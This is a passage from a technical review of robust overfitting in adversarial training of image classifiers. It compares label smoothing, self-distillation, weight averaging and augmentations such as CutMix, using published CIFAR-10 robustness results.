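where $y$ is the one-hot label. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the nine wrong classes gets 0.01.

A network converts its output scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to $e$ raised to the difference between their scores. To match the smoothed label exactly, the network must score the correct class higher than each wrong class by ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5. With a one-hot label, no finite gap gives an exact match, so the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

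The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the target. With a one-hot label, this is negative for the correct class however confident the network is, so training always pushes that score up. With the smoothed label, training pushes the score down once the predicted probability passes 0.91. When the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by 10, the one-hot loss is 0.0004, close to its minimum of zero, while the smoothed loss is 0.90, compared with a minimum of 0.50.

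One-hot labels keep pushing a network to be more confident throughout training. Ordinary training tolerates this well, but adversarial training does not. One proposed explanation is that the labels are wrong for perturbed images. Another is that one-hot labels make the network discard useful features.

### Wrong labels on perturbed images

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trace robust overfitting to a mismatch between image and label. The attack pushes a training image towards other classes, which changes the probability that it belongs to each class, but adversarial training keeps the original image's label.

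Suppose that a perturbed image of a car has a 90% chance of being a car and a 10% chance of being something else. Across many such images, the label "car" is wrong for about one in ten. Since the attack perturbs every training image, even a slight shift in the probabilities adds a lot of label noise. The network first learns the patterns that most of the labels support. Later, it has enough capacity to memorise the remaining labels, including the wrong ones, which harms its predictions on new images. If the shift were the same for every image and spread evenly over the wrong classes, a smoothed label with α = 0.11 would match the true probabilities.

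Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it is

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here ε is the perturbation limit and $q$ is the average probability that the original images belong to their labelled classes. $L$ limits how fast the class probabilities change between nearby images, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of those probabilities. For small perturbations, the bound grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the original images. Nobody can check the curvature assumptions on real photographs, so the experiments matter more than the bound.

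In the most direct experiment, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran ordinary training on the fixed result. Training clearly overfitted when the perturbation limit was 16/255, but not on the original images or with random noise as large as 80/255. The overfitting therefore comes from perturbations aimed at other classes, and it occurs even without an attack at each training step. In further experiments with adversarial training, robust overfitting was weaker when the perturbations were smaller or when the training set contained only images that an ensemble of networks classified with high confidence.

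They also trained for longer than Rice and colleagues had. With a fixed learning rate and a 28-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 5, robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell and then began to recover after about 1,000 epochs. In ordinary training, this double descent over time usually requires many wrong labels, so finding it here supports the label-noise explanation. It also qualifies the earlier conclusion that robust overfitting and double descent are separate. The recovery has little practical use, because it takes so long and did not appear within 1,000 epochs under the usual stepwise cuts in the learning rate.

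One objection is that a person looking at a photograph of a car perturbed by 8/255 still sees a car. Dong and colleagues cannot observe the true class probabilities of perturbed images, so they approximate them with the predictions of an adversarially trained network, which may reflect the network's weaknesses as much as any real ambiguity. Wrong labels may explain much of the decline in robustness on photographs, but robust overfitting can also occur without them. In the regression model of Donhauser and colleagues, fitting the data perfectly reduced robustness even though the attacker could not change the correct answer.

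### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* gives a more recent explanation, based on features that classes share rather than on whether the labels are correct. Cars and trucks, for example, both have wheels. Wheels help the network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". A car's one-hot label sets the target for "truck" at zero, so this extra score adds to the loss. Early in training, using wheels still lowers the loss overall. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. It then has less other evidence to use when an attack disturbs those features.

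To measure this, the paper uses the network's last layer, which multiplies each feature by a separate weight for each class. The paper averages these products over the perturbed test images of each class, computes the cosine similarity between every pair of classes, and adds up the positive similarities. In CIFAR-10 training at 8/255, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 at the last. In a network trained with distillation, the best and last checkpoints differed little.

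A linear model with three classes shows why an attack would make shared features less useful. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training maximises the worst-case margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class, with a small penalty on the weights.

The attacker can weaken the evidence for the correct class by ε and add ε to the evidence for the rival, which costs 2ε per unit of weight. A class's own feature remains worth using while μ − 2ε is positive. Shared features are worth less. The feature shared with the rival raises both scores equally and cancels, which leaves only the feature shared with the third class. The strongest rival is the one for which this remaining feature is weaker, and the smaller of two normally distributed values averages μ − σ/√π. A shared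 feature is therefore worth using only while

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\epsilon > 0$$

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training keeps the class's own feature up to ε = 0.5 but gives the shared features no weight from ε = 0.36. Between these values, the paper proves that some weight on the shared features would raise robust accuracy. Label smoothing lets training keep them under larger perturbations because it rewards giving the wrong classes a small score.

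In measurements on real networks, reliance on shared features and robust accuracy fall together, but this does not prove that one causes the other. The classes in the linear model are also symmetrical, so spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes is as good there as any other choice. In CIFAR-10, a car resembles a truck far more than it resembles a frog, so a label that reflects this resemblance might preserve more shared features than uniform smoothing does.

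### Label smoothing on CIFAR-10

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested smoothing strengths from 0 to 0.4 without extra data. They trained a ResNet-18 and a 34-layer Wide ResNet with width factor 10 on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives the best checkpoint's robust accuracy (%) under ten-step PGD with five restarts and under AutoAttack.

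| α | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, PGD | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| 0.1 | 54.04 | 48.76 | 56.88 | 52.74 |
| 0.2 | 54.22 | 49.20 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
| 0.3 | 54.34 | 49.24 | 57.55 | 52.70 |
| 0.4 | 54.13 | 48.83 | 57.63 | 52.71 |

Label smoothing raises accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.7 points on the ResNet-18 (at α = 0.3) and 0.8 points on the Wide ResNet (at α = 0.2). Higher values of α give smaller gains. Clean accuracy changes by at most about 0.2 points.

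Since these are best checkpoints, the gains come on top of early stopping, but they are small. When Pang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES five times from different random seeds, AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. A gain of 0.7 or 0.8 is therefore probably real, although choosing the best α on the test set inflates it a little. Weight decay, which papers often leave unmentioned, has a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved the Wide ResNet's AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%.

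The gain also shrinks when the network already has other improvements. Pang and colleagues replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, with the smoother Softplus. Smoothing at 0.1 then raised AutoAttack accuracy on the same Wide ResNet only from 52.70% to 53.01%. On a network twice as wide, accuracy rose from 53.64% to 53.66% with smoothing at 0.1 and fell to 53.39% at 0.2. They recommend a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

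The experiment does not show how much smoothing narrows the overfitting gap, because it includes no final checkpoints and training ended at epoch 110, only ten epochs after the first learning rate cut.

### Gradient masking

A gain of half a point under PGD could also mean that the attack has become less effective. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist within the permitted limit.

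Smoothing removes one source of this problem and may add another. A network that keeps its score gap near 4.5 is seldom confident enough for the gradient of the cross-entropy to vanish. But smoothing also penalises a gap that is too wide, which pulls the scores towards fixed values. A network can reach these values by making the loss nearly flat around each training image without moving the decision boundary farther away. Where the loss is flat, the sign of the gradient depends on small local variations and is an unreliable indicator of the direction of the nearest wrong prediction, so a short PGD attack can wander and fail.

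Some researchers have proposed using label smoothing instead of adversarial training, but masking is a particular danger in that case. Pang and colleagues note that attacks with more steps, or attacks designed for the defence, broke networks trained this way.

AutoAttack guards against masking with its adaptive step size, its scale-free DLR loss and the gradient-free Square Attack. Another check is a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on a separate network, such as one trained with one-hot labels, and applies them to the smoothed network. If they succeed more often than a direct attack on the smoothed network, the direct attack must have failed to find some adversarial examples because that network's gradients were unreliable. A low transfer success rate does not rule out masking, because many adversarial examples fail to transfer anyway.

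Pang and colleagues used longer attacks and gradient-free attacks. The table compares their results for the ResNet-18. The two 1,000-step PGD attacks, each with ten restarts, differ only in that one maximises the cross-entropy and the other maximises the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one. RayS uses only the predicted class, and SPSA estimates gradients from the output scores.

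| Attack | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 53.58 | 54.22 | 54.13 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, cross-entropy | 52.31 | 52.92 | 52.96 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, margin | 50.55 | 50.90 | 50.44 |
| AutoAttack | 48.51 | 49.20 | 48.83 |
| RayS | 53.34 | 53.66 | 53.40 |
| SPSA | 61.69 | 61.93 | 61.53 |

At α = 0.2, robust accuracy improves under every attack, so the gain is unlikely to be only an artefact of masking. At α = 0.4, it still rises by more than half a point under both attacks on the cross-entropy, but falls slightly under the attack on the margin and SPSA. The standard PGD test therefore slightly overstates this network's robustness when smoothing is strong. Running the attack for 100 times as many steps did not correct this, but changing the loss did. The differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but they are a good reason to evaluate softened labels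 with AutoAttack.

### Labels from a robust teacher

Uniform smoothing gives "truck" and "frog" the same probability for every image of a car. Knowledge distillation instead computes a label for each image. It trains one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the two networks have the same architecture.

Chen and colleagues applied self-distillation to robust overfitting in 2021. The trainer first runs ordinary adversarial training to obtain a robust teacher. A new student then starts from scratch. For each training image, PGD creates a perturbed version $x'$, the teacher predicts its class probabilities, and the student trains towards the label

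$$\lambda\, f_{\text{teacher}}(x';\,T) + (1-\lambda)\, y$$

The temperature $T$ divides the teacher's scores before the softmax, so a higher temperature gives more even probabilities. The mixing weight λ determines how much of the label comes from the teacher. Chen and colleagues used $T$ = 2 and λ = 0.5.

Suppose the teacher gives a perturbed image of a car a score of 3 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. At $T$ = 2, the corresponding probabilities are 0.29, 0.18 and 0.07. Mixing them equally with the one-hot label gives 0.65 for "car", 0.09 for "truck" and 0.03 for each other class, so the student learns to rate "truck" as more likely than the other wrong classes.

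Dong and colleagues argue that the best settings bring the labels closest to the true class probabilities. They search for the $T$ and λ that give perturbed validation images the highest average log-probability for their correct classes. On CIFAR-10, they found $T$ = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. With these settings, the same car would get 0.51 for "car", 0.16 for "truck" and 0.04 for each other class, so the label depends more on the teacher and separates "truck" more clearly from the rest.

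The tests of both settings used a pre-activation ResNet-18 at 8/255. With one-hot labels, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%. Self-distillation with the settings of Chen and colleagues peaked at 48.76% and ended at 46.33%. With the searched settings, it peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%, a drop of only 0.25 points.

Early stopping would provide most of that improvement. The searched labels add 7.4 points at the end of training, but only 1.7 at the best checkpoint. That 1.7-point gain is still about twice what uniform smoothing achieved in the experiments of Pang and colleagues. On a Wide ResNet with 34 layers and width factor 10, the best checkpoint improved by a similar amount, from 52.29% to 54.17%. With TRADES, it rose only from 48.50% to 48.75%. TRADES already compares the network's predictions on perturbed images with its own softer predictions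 on the originals, which may be why a teacher adds so little.

The searched labels also outperform one-hot labels under attacks that don't use gradients. At the best checkpoint, they raised accuracy from 53.47% to 55.23% under Square Attack and from 55.76% to 57.74% under RayS. These gains are at least as large as the one under AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the improvement.

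Self-distillation requires two full training runs, one for the teacher and one for the student. Lee and Chung found that a teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduced the student's overfitting, while a teacher saved at the end of training made it worse. The method therefore still depends on early stopping, at least for the teacher.

### Labels from the network's own running average

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, avoid the first training run by using a running average of the weights of the network being trained as the teacher. This teacher is nearly useless at the start and becomes more accurate during training, so the method adjusts the labels over time.

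The temperature starts high, making the teacher's probabilities nearly uniform. It then falls along a cosine curve while the teacher's share of the label, λ, rises. The labels therefore begin close to uniform smoothing and gradually come to reflect the similarities between classes.

The teacher may also be wrong about an image. If its favourite class has probability $P_{\max}$ and the correct class only $P_y$, the method reduces the mixing weight for that image to

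$$\lambda_i = \lambda - (P_{\max} - P_y)$$

with a minimum of zero. Take λ = 0.9 and a car for which the teacher gives 0.5 to "truck" and 0.3 to "car". Without the correction, the label would be 0.45 for "truck" and 0.37 for "car", and would teach the wrong class. The correction lowers the weight to 0.7, and the label becomes 0.35 for "truck" and 0.51 for "car".

The teacher labels the original image, and the method uses that label both to generate the perturbation and to train on the perturbed image. Wu and colleagues justify using one label for both versions by observing that a robust network's predictions change little under attack. Dong and colleagues instead start from the change that the attack causes.

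The next table compares the two methods by their accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. Dong and colleagues used a pre-activation ResNet-18, and Wu and colleagues used a ResNet-18. Both groups trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Labels | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot (Dong and colleagues) | 47.35 | 41.42 | 24.79 | 19.75 |
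| Self-distillation, $T$ = 2, λ = 0.5 | 48.76 | 46.33 | 25.77 | 23.58 |
| Self-distillation, searched settings | 49.05 | 48.80 | 26.36 | 26.24 |
| One-hot (Wu and colleagues) | 48.81 | 43.19 | 24.95 | 19.66 |
| Annealed self-distillation | 50.38 | 47.18 | 26.87 | 24.23 |

The annealed method's best checkpoints score highest in the table, but its one-hot baseline on CIFAR-10 is also 1.5 points higher. At the peak, each method improves on its own baseline by 1.6 to 1.9 points on both datasets. The methods differ more at the end of training, where the annealed method still loses 3.2 points on CIFAR-10. A plausible reason is that its teacher, a copy of the same network, begins to overfit along with the student. For someone who keeps the best checkpoint, the annealed method gives about the same gain with half the training.

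It also improved TRADES on CIFAR-10, raising robust accuracy from 50.10% to 51.02% at the best checkpoint and from 48.17% to 50.40% at the final one. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, both checkpoints became more robust, the best by 1.7 points, but the overfitting gap grew from 0.93 to 1.27 points, so comparing gaps alone would have favored the less robust method.

### How much comes from weight averaging

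The full method of Chen and colleagues also included weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights, and a second teacher trained without adversarial examples. Papers often credit the combined result to soft labels, although weight averaging can raise robust accuracy without any change to the labels.

The experiments of Dong and colleagues partly separate the effect of soft labels from that of the two additions. On CIFAR-10, adding both parts to self-distillation with the original settings raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.76% to 49.98% at the best checkpoint and from 46.33% to 49.89% at the final one. With the searched settings, accuracy rose from 49.05% to 50.03% at the best checkpoint and from 48.80% to 50.05% at the final one. Well-chosen soft labels therefore almost close the gap between the best and final checkpoints on their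 own. The two additions contribute about one further point at the best checkpoint, but the experiment introduces them together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

With poorly chosen soft labels, the result depends on how the averaging is done. When Dong and colleagues changed the averaging's decay rate and starting epoch, accuracy with the original settings again fell about one point after its peak, compared with 0.1 points with the searched settings. The difference was larger on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. With its original settings, the complete method peaked there at 47.88%, about the same as one-hot training (47.83%), and ended at 46.46%. With searched settings, it peaked at 50.58% and ended at 50.09%.

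Annealed self-distillation overlaps with weight averaging because the weight-averaged model produces the training labels. Wu and colleagues treat evaluation with the averaged weights as a separate addition, so the gains in the table above come from training on that model's predictions and do not include the further benefit of using it as the final model.

### Why a more robust teacher can fail

A more robust teacher often does not produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung compared students of many publicly available robust networks and found that the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack correlated negatively with the student's robustness.

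They explain this through the training images that a given architecture cannot learn robustly. A large teacher may classify such an image correctly and with confidence, using features that a smaller student cannot represent. With two classes, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score for the correct class is simply

$$p_{\text{student}} - p_{\text{teacher}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the correct class. On an image it cannot learn, the student starts near 0.5. If the teacher is also at 0.5, the gradient is zero and the image has no effect. If the teacher is close to 1, the gradient is about −0.5, the same as with a one-hot label. The student has no suitable feature with which to raise its score, so it memorises noise in that particular image, and an attacker can exploit the memorised noise on new images.

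Lee and Chung proved this for a two-layer network that cannot represent one of the features at all, a stricter limitation than any real student has. They then tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. A ResNet-18 overfitted more as they replaced more images, both under ordinary PGD training and with a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy remained stable even at 20%.

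Lee and Chung measured a teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions on the unlearnable images. For ten classes, entropy ranges from 0 for complete certainty to ln 10, or 2.30, for a uniform guess. One teacher, a 70-layer Wide ResNet, had an entropy of 0.059, roughly that of a prediction with 99% on one class. The other, with 34 layers, had an entropy of 1.882. They trained students from each teacher with five distillation methods. At the end of training, the confident teacher's students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack and had lost 7.2 points of robust accuracy since their peak. The uncertain teacher's students averaged 50.59% and had lost 0.5 points.

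The teacher mattered far more than the distillation method. The confident teacher's students ended with accuracy close to that of the final one-hot checkpoints in the table above, as the theory predicts, although the set-ups differ. The uncertain teacher probably also raised its students' peak accuracy, because the two groups differ more in final accuracy than in how much accuracy they lost after the peak.

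These two teachers differ in size and training as well as in entropy, so comparing them cannot show that uncertainty is the cause. The wider set of teachers gives stronger evidence, since the students' robust accuracy rose with the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images. To choose a teacher, Lee and Chung recommend training one network with PGD, collecting the images it misclassifies at its most robust epoch, and measuring each candidate's entropy on them under attack.

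Their explanation also implies that only some labels need softening. If robust overfitting comes from a limited set of images that the student cannot learn, softening the labels of other images may achieve little, whereas label noise on every perturbed image would call for softening them all. Uniform smoothing softens every label equally, which may be one reason its gains are so small.

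## Image augmentation and weight averaging

Image augmentation randomly changes each training image, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same pixels twice. It is a standard remedy for overfitting in ordinary training. In adversarial training, the newer kinds of augmentation seemed to add nothing to early stopping until 2021, when researchers combined them with weight averaging and gained about three percentage points of robust accuracy. Work from 2023 found gains of about two and a half points without averaging, but only with augmentation tuned for adversarial training.

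### Operations on the image and the label

Pad-and-crop is already part of nearly every CIFAR-10 training recipe. It adds a 4-pixel border around the 32-by-32 image and cuts a random 32-by-32 square out of the result. There are 81 possible squares, and a random horizontal flip doubles the number of versions to 162, all with the same label.

Cutout covers a random square of the image with a flat colour, such as the dataset's average colour, and also leaves the label unchanged. A 16-by-16 square hides a quarter of the image if it lies entirely inside it.

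MixUp blends two training images, $x_a$ and $x_b$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)y_b$$

For each pair, it draws λ from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image. At α = 1.4, only about an eighth are, and most blends are visibly mixed.

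CutMix pastes a square patch from one image into another and weights the labels by area. If a 16-by-16 patch of a frog is pasted into a 32-by-32 photograph of a car, the label becomes 0.75 for "car" and 0.25 for "frog". MixUp with λ = 0.75 would give the same label, but it would blend a faint frog across the whole picture, while CutMix takes each pixel unchanged from one of the two photographs. Like label smoothing, both methods soften the labels, but they give the extra probability to a class that is in the picture.

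The trainer augments each image before attacking it. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found the opposite order significantly worse, because pasting or covering part of an attacked image destroys some of the perturbation, so the network trains on a weaker attack.

### Cutout and MixUp in 2020

Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and MixUp on the pre-activation ResNet-18, with ten-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They varied the side length of the Cutout square from 2 to 20 pixels and MixUp's α from 0.2 to 2.0. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 51.2% with the best Cutout setting (14 pixels) and 50.9% with the best MixUp setting (α = 1.4). Early stopping on held-out images had given 53.1%.

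Early stopping on top of augmentation changed little. The best checkpoint reached 53.3% with Cutout, the same as without it, and 53.7% with MixUp.

No setting in the sweeps worked, because mild augmentation left the overfitting in place and strong augmentation made the images so hard to learn that the network became less robust overall. With Cutout, robust accuracy declined after its peak at every patch size, though more slowly with larger patches. With MixUp, the curves were much noisier but drifted upwards throughout training. The 2.8-point gap between MixUp's best and final checkpoints is therefore probably mostly noise, since it is the difference between the highest of 200 noisy epochs and the average of the last five, which had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. MixUp did largely stop the decline, but the network settled at a lower robust accuracy than an early-stopped network without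 MixUp.

Rebuffi and colleagues count three papers that had tried such augmentations on adversarially trained networks by 2021, all without success.

### How the running average works

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, θ′, and after every training step moves it slightly towards the current weights θ:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training continues on θ as usual, and only evaluation uses θ′. With decay rate τ, weights from $k$ steps ago make up a share $(1-\tau)\tau^k$ of the average, so the mean age of the weights in it is about $1/(1-\tau)$ steps. Roughly 63% of the average comes from the last $1/(1-\tau)$ steps and 95% from the last $3/(1-\tau)$.

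An epoch on CIFAR-10 takes about 98 steps with batches of 512. At that batch size, a weight average with τ = 0.999 covers about the last 1,000 steps, or ten epochs, and one with τ = 0.9925 covers the last 133 steps, or 1.4 epochs. With batches of 128, an average with τ = 0.999 covers only about 2.6 epochs, so a decay rate copied from a paper that used a different batch size may give a much shorter or longer average than intended.

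It is not obvious that averaging weights should produce a good network at all. One justification is that, over a small enough region, the network's output $f$ is roughly linear in its weights. For a snapshot $\theta_i$ of the weights,

$$f(\theta_i) \approx f(\theta') + \nabla f(\theta')\cdot(\theta_i-\theta')$$

The last term averages to zero over the snapshots in θ′ because θ′ is their average. The averaged network therefore gives approximately the average of the snapshots' outputs. It works like an ensemble of hundreds of recent networks but takes no more compute to run than one. Chen and colleagues, who proposed self-distillation against robust overfitting, gave another reason averaging helps, that averaged weights lie in a flatter region of the loss, and both explanations may be true.

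### Why averaging alone still overfits

Old weights gradually lose their influence on the moving average, so once the network has been overfitting for longer than the effective averaging window, the average has overfitted too. *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) measured this on CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained with pad-and-crop at 8/255. Averaging raised the best checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.2% to 49.2% but the final checkpoint's only from 42.5% to 42.9%, so the overfitting gap between them grew slightly, from 5.7 to 6.3 points.

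Averaging over a longer period does not solve the problem. When Rebuffi and colleagues varied τ with pad-and-crop, robust accuracy was highest at 0.9925 and fell at higher values because the average included too many weakened snapshots. This preference for a shorter average is consistent with the brief peak in robust accuracy after the learning rate is cut. Ten epochs after the cut, snapshots from before it still make up more than a third of an average with τ = 0.999. By the time those snapshots contribute little, the newer ones have begun to overfit.

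When averaging starts matters for a similar reason. Rebuffi and colleagues saw the averaged network's accuracy drop briefly just after the learning-rate cut, which they attributed to averaging very different weights. The linear approximation fails when the weights are that far apart. Starting the average after the cut would avoid the drop, but with pad-and-crop only a few good snapshots remain to average. If robust accuracy stays level after the cut, the trainer can wait until the old weights contribute little to the average.

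### CutMix with a long average

Rebuffi and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help most when successive snapshots stay equally robust. They had seen this when training with 500,000 extra images, where the model did not overfit and still benefited from averaging. An augmentation that only stops robustness from declining might therefore be useful with averaging, even if it does not make the best single checkpoint more robust.

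The experiments used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and width factor 10 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Training used TRADES with a ten-step attack and ran for 400 epochs with batches of 512, a weight-averaging decay rate of τ = 0.999, and a single tenfold cut in the learning rate two thirds of the way through. Two networks were trained for each setting, with early stopping based on accuracy under 40-step PGD on 1,024 held-out images, and the network that did better on those images was kept.

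The test-set evaluation combined the two Auto-PGD attacks, on the cross-entropy and DLR losses, with MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10 this combination is about as strong as AutoAttack: the main CutMix network's robust accuracy was 57.50% under the combination and 57.61% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack found no further adversarial examples, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results.

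Weight averaging raised robust accuracy from 53.7% to 54.4% with pad-and-crop and from about 52.5% to 57.5% with CutMix. Without averaging, CutMix did not improve on pad-and-crop. During CutMix training, robust accuracy without averaging stayed flat after the learning rate was cut, while the averaged network's robust accuracy kept rising until the end.

The next table gives the robust accuracy (%) of other residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the same combined attack. All of them use weight averaging.

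| Network | Pad-and-crop | CutMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.5 | 54.8 | 2.3 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers, width 10 | 54.4 | 57.5 | 3.1 |
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 10 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 3.0 |
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 20 | 55.7 | 59.3 | 3.6 |
| Wide ResNet, 70 layers, width 16 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 2.9 |

The gain is smaller on the two ordinary ResNets, which probably lack the capacity to fit such varied images under attack. CutMix also lowers their clean accuracy but raises that of the Wide ResNets.

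CutMix also raised robust accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 128/255, from 72.6% to 76.1% on the 28-layer network and from 74.5% to 76.7% on the 70-layer one.

On other datasets, at 8/255 in ℓ∞, the gains vary. With the 28-layer network, robust accuracy rose from 28.8% to 30.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 21.8% to 23.8% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but only from 56.8% to 57.3% on SVHN. SVHN's house-number photographs often show several digits but are labelled with just one, so a patch with another digit may make it unclear which digit the label refers to. AutoAttack lowered the CutMix score on CIFAR-100 to 29.8%, so the CIFAR-100 figures above are somewhat too high to compare with AutoAttack results.

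### The value of pad-and-crop

One comparison does not fit this explanation. Without augmentation, averaging raised the 28-layer network's score on CIFAR-10 from 42.3% to 49.7%. This gain of 7.5 points was larger than the gain with CutMix, even though the network trained without augmentation presumably overfits the most in the experiment and so should have benefited least. The benefit of averaging must therefore depend on more than the stability of successive snapshots.

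In the same figures, pad-and-crop adds 11.4 points without averaging and 4.7 with it, more than moving from pad-and-crop to CutMix adds. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) also found that classical augmentations matter. It compared five augmentation methods and found that those proposed specifically to improve robustness did so only when combined with classical operations such as flips and rotations, and made robustness worse when used alone.

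### Patch size, mixing strength and colour

With Cutout and CutMix, Rebuffi and colleagues got the highest robust accuracy using patches 20 pixels wide, which cover up to 39% of the image. MixUp worked best at α = 0.2, the setting that alters most images the least, and robust accuracy fell steadily as α rose. Rice and colleagues had preferred α = 1.4. They wanted the most robust final checkpoint without weight averaging, and stronger mixing helps with this because it suppresses the decline in robust accuracy during training, though the two studies also used different networks and training losses.

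At its best setting, MixUp with weight averaging reached only about 55.5%, one point above pad-and-crop. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that networks under attack need intact low-level features, such as edges and textures. Blending disturbs these features across the whole image, whereas a pasted patch disturbs them only along its border.

To test this, they trained with one operation at a time from RandAugment, a method that applies randomly chosen changes of colour and geometry. Invert, which turns the image into a negative, left robust accuracy five to seven points below that of the median operation. Posterize, which reduces the number of brightness levels, lowered it by about four points at the higher of two strengths. Solarize, which inverts only the brighter pixels, lowered it by two points at the lower strength but not at the higher. Only the results for Invert and the stronger Posterize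 are clear evidence, because a difference of a point or two on the held-out images can easily be due to chance.

With weight averaging, ordinary RandAugment reached 55.5% on the test set. Dropping the three harmful operations raised this to 56.5%. Adding CutMix to the reduced version gave 58.1%, compared with 57.5% for CutMix alone. AutoAugment, a set of augmentation rules that an automatic search had tuned for ordinary training, reached 55.7%.

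### Evidence that the average acts as an ensemble

An ensemble corrects errors only if its members are about equally good and make different mistakes. To check this for CutMix, Rebuffi and colleagues took three snapshots from one training run without weight averaging. All three had nearly the same robust accuracy, but each failed under attack on an average of 888 test images, out of 10,000, that the other two classified correctly.

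About 2,660 images, more than a quarter of the test set, were therefore misclassified by exactly one of the three snapshots. A majority vote on these results would classify all of them correctly. The real benefit of voting is much smaller, because the images in this check were perturbed separately for each snapshot. An attacker facing an ensemble can look for a single perturbation that fools most of its members at once.

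Ensembles of separately trained networks give a fairer measure of the gain. Averaging the predictions of two CutMix networks raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points, to 56.4%. Two pad-and-crop networks together reached 55.7%. This is 1.3 points above the single-network figure that Rebuffi and colleagues quote, which matches their result for a network with weight averaging. Measured from the network without weight averaging, the gain is 2.0 points, still well below the gain for CutMix.

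A single CutMix run with weight averaging scored 57.5%, higher than the ensemble of two. With pad-and-crop, the ensemble scored higher, at 55.7% compared with 54.4% for the averaged run. This would be expected if pad-and-crop networks are worth combining but the later snapshots of any one run are too weak to include in the average. The results of the sweep over τ are consistent with this explanation. Robust accuracy rose with every increase in the decay rate for CutMix, but peaked at a memory of 1.4 epochs for pad-and-crop.

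### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling argue that the earlier attempts failed because of the augmentations themselves, and that well-chosen ones can improve robustness without averaging. They separate two properties, how hard an augmentation makes the images and how varied it makes them. To measure hardness, they take a network adversarially trained without augmentation and compare its robust accuracy on the test images before and after augmentation:

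$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented images}}$$

If the network scores 50% on the originals and 40% on rotated copies, rotation by that angle has a hardness of 1.25.

They calibrated operations such as rotation, shearing and Cutout to common levels of hardness and trained each network with one operation at a fixed strength. The overfitting gap generally shrank as hardness rose. At the lowest levels, a few operations improved both clean and robust accuracy. At higher levels, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy kept rising, and eventually both fell even though the gap continued to shrink.

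The diversity experiments held hardness roughly constant while enlarging the pool of operations from none to ten, moving the Cutout square around instead of keeping it in one place, or drawing strengths from a wider range with the same average. A larger pool and a moving square both narrowed the gap and improved robust and clean accuracy at the end of training. A wider range of strengths clearly improved robustness for Cutout, rotation and a new cropping method, but hardly at all for other operations. Because these results come from final checkpoints, early stopping alone would have given some of this improvement.

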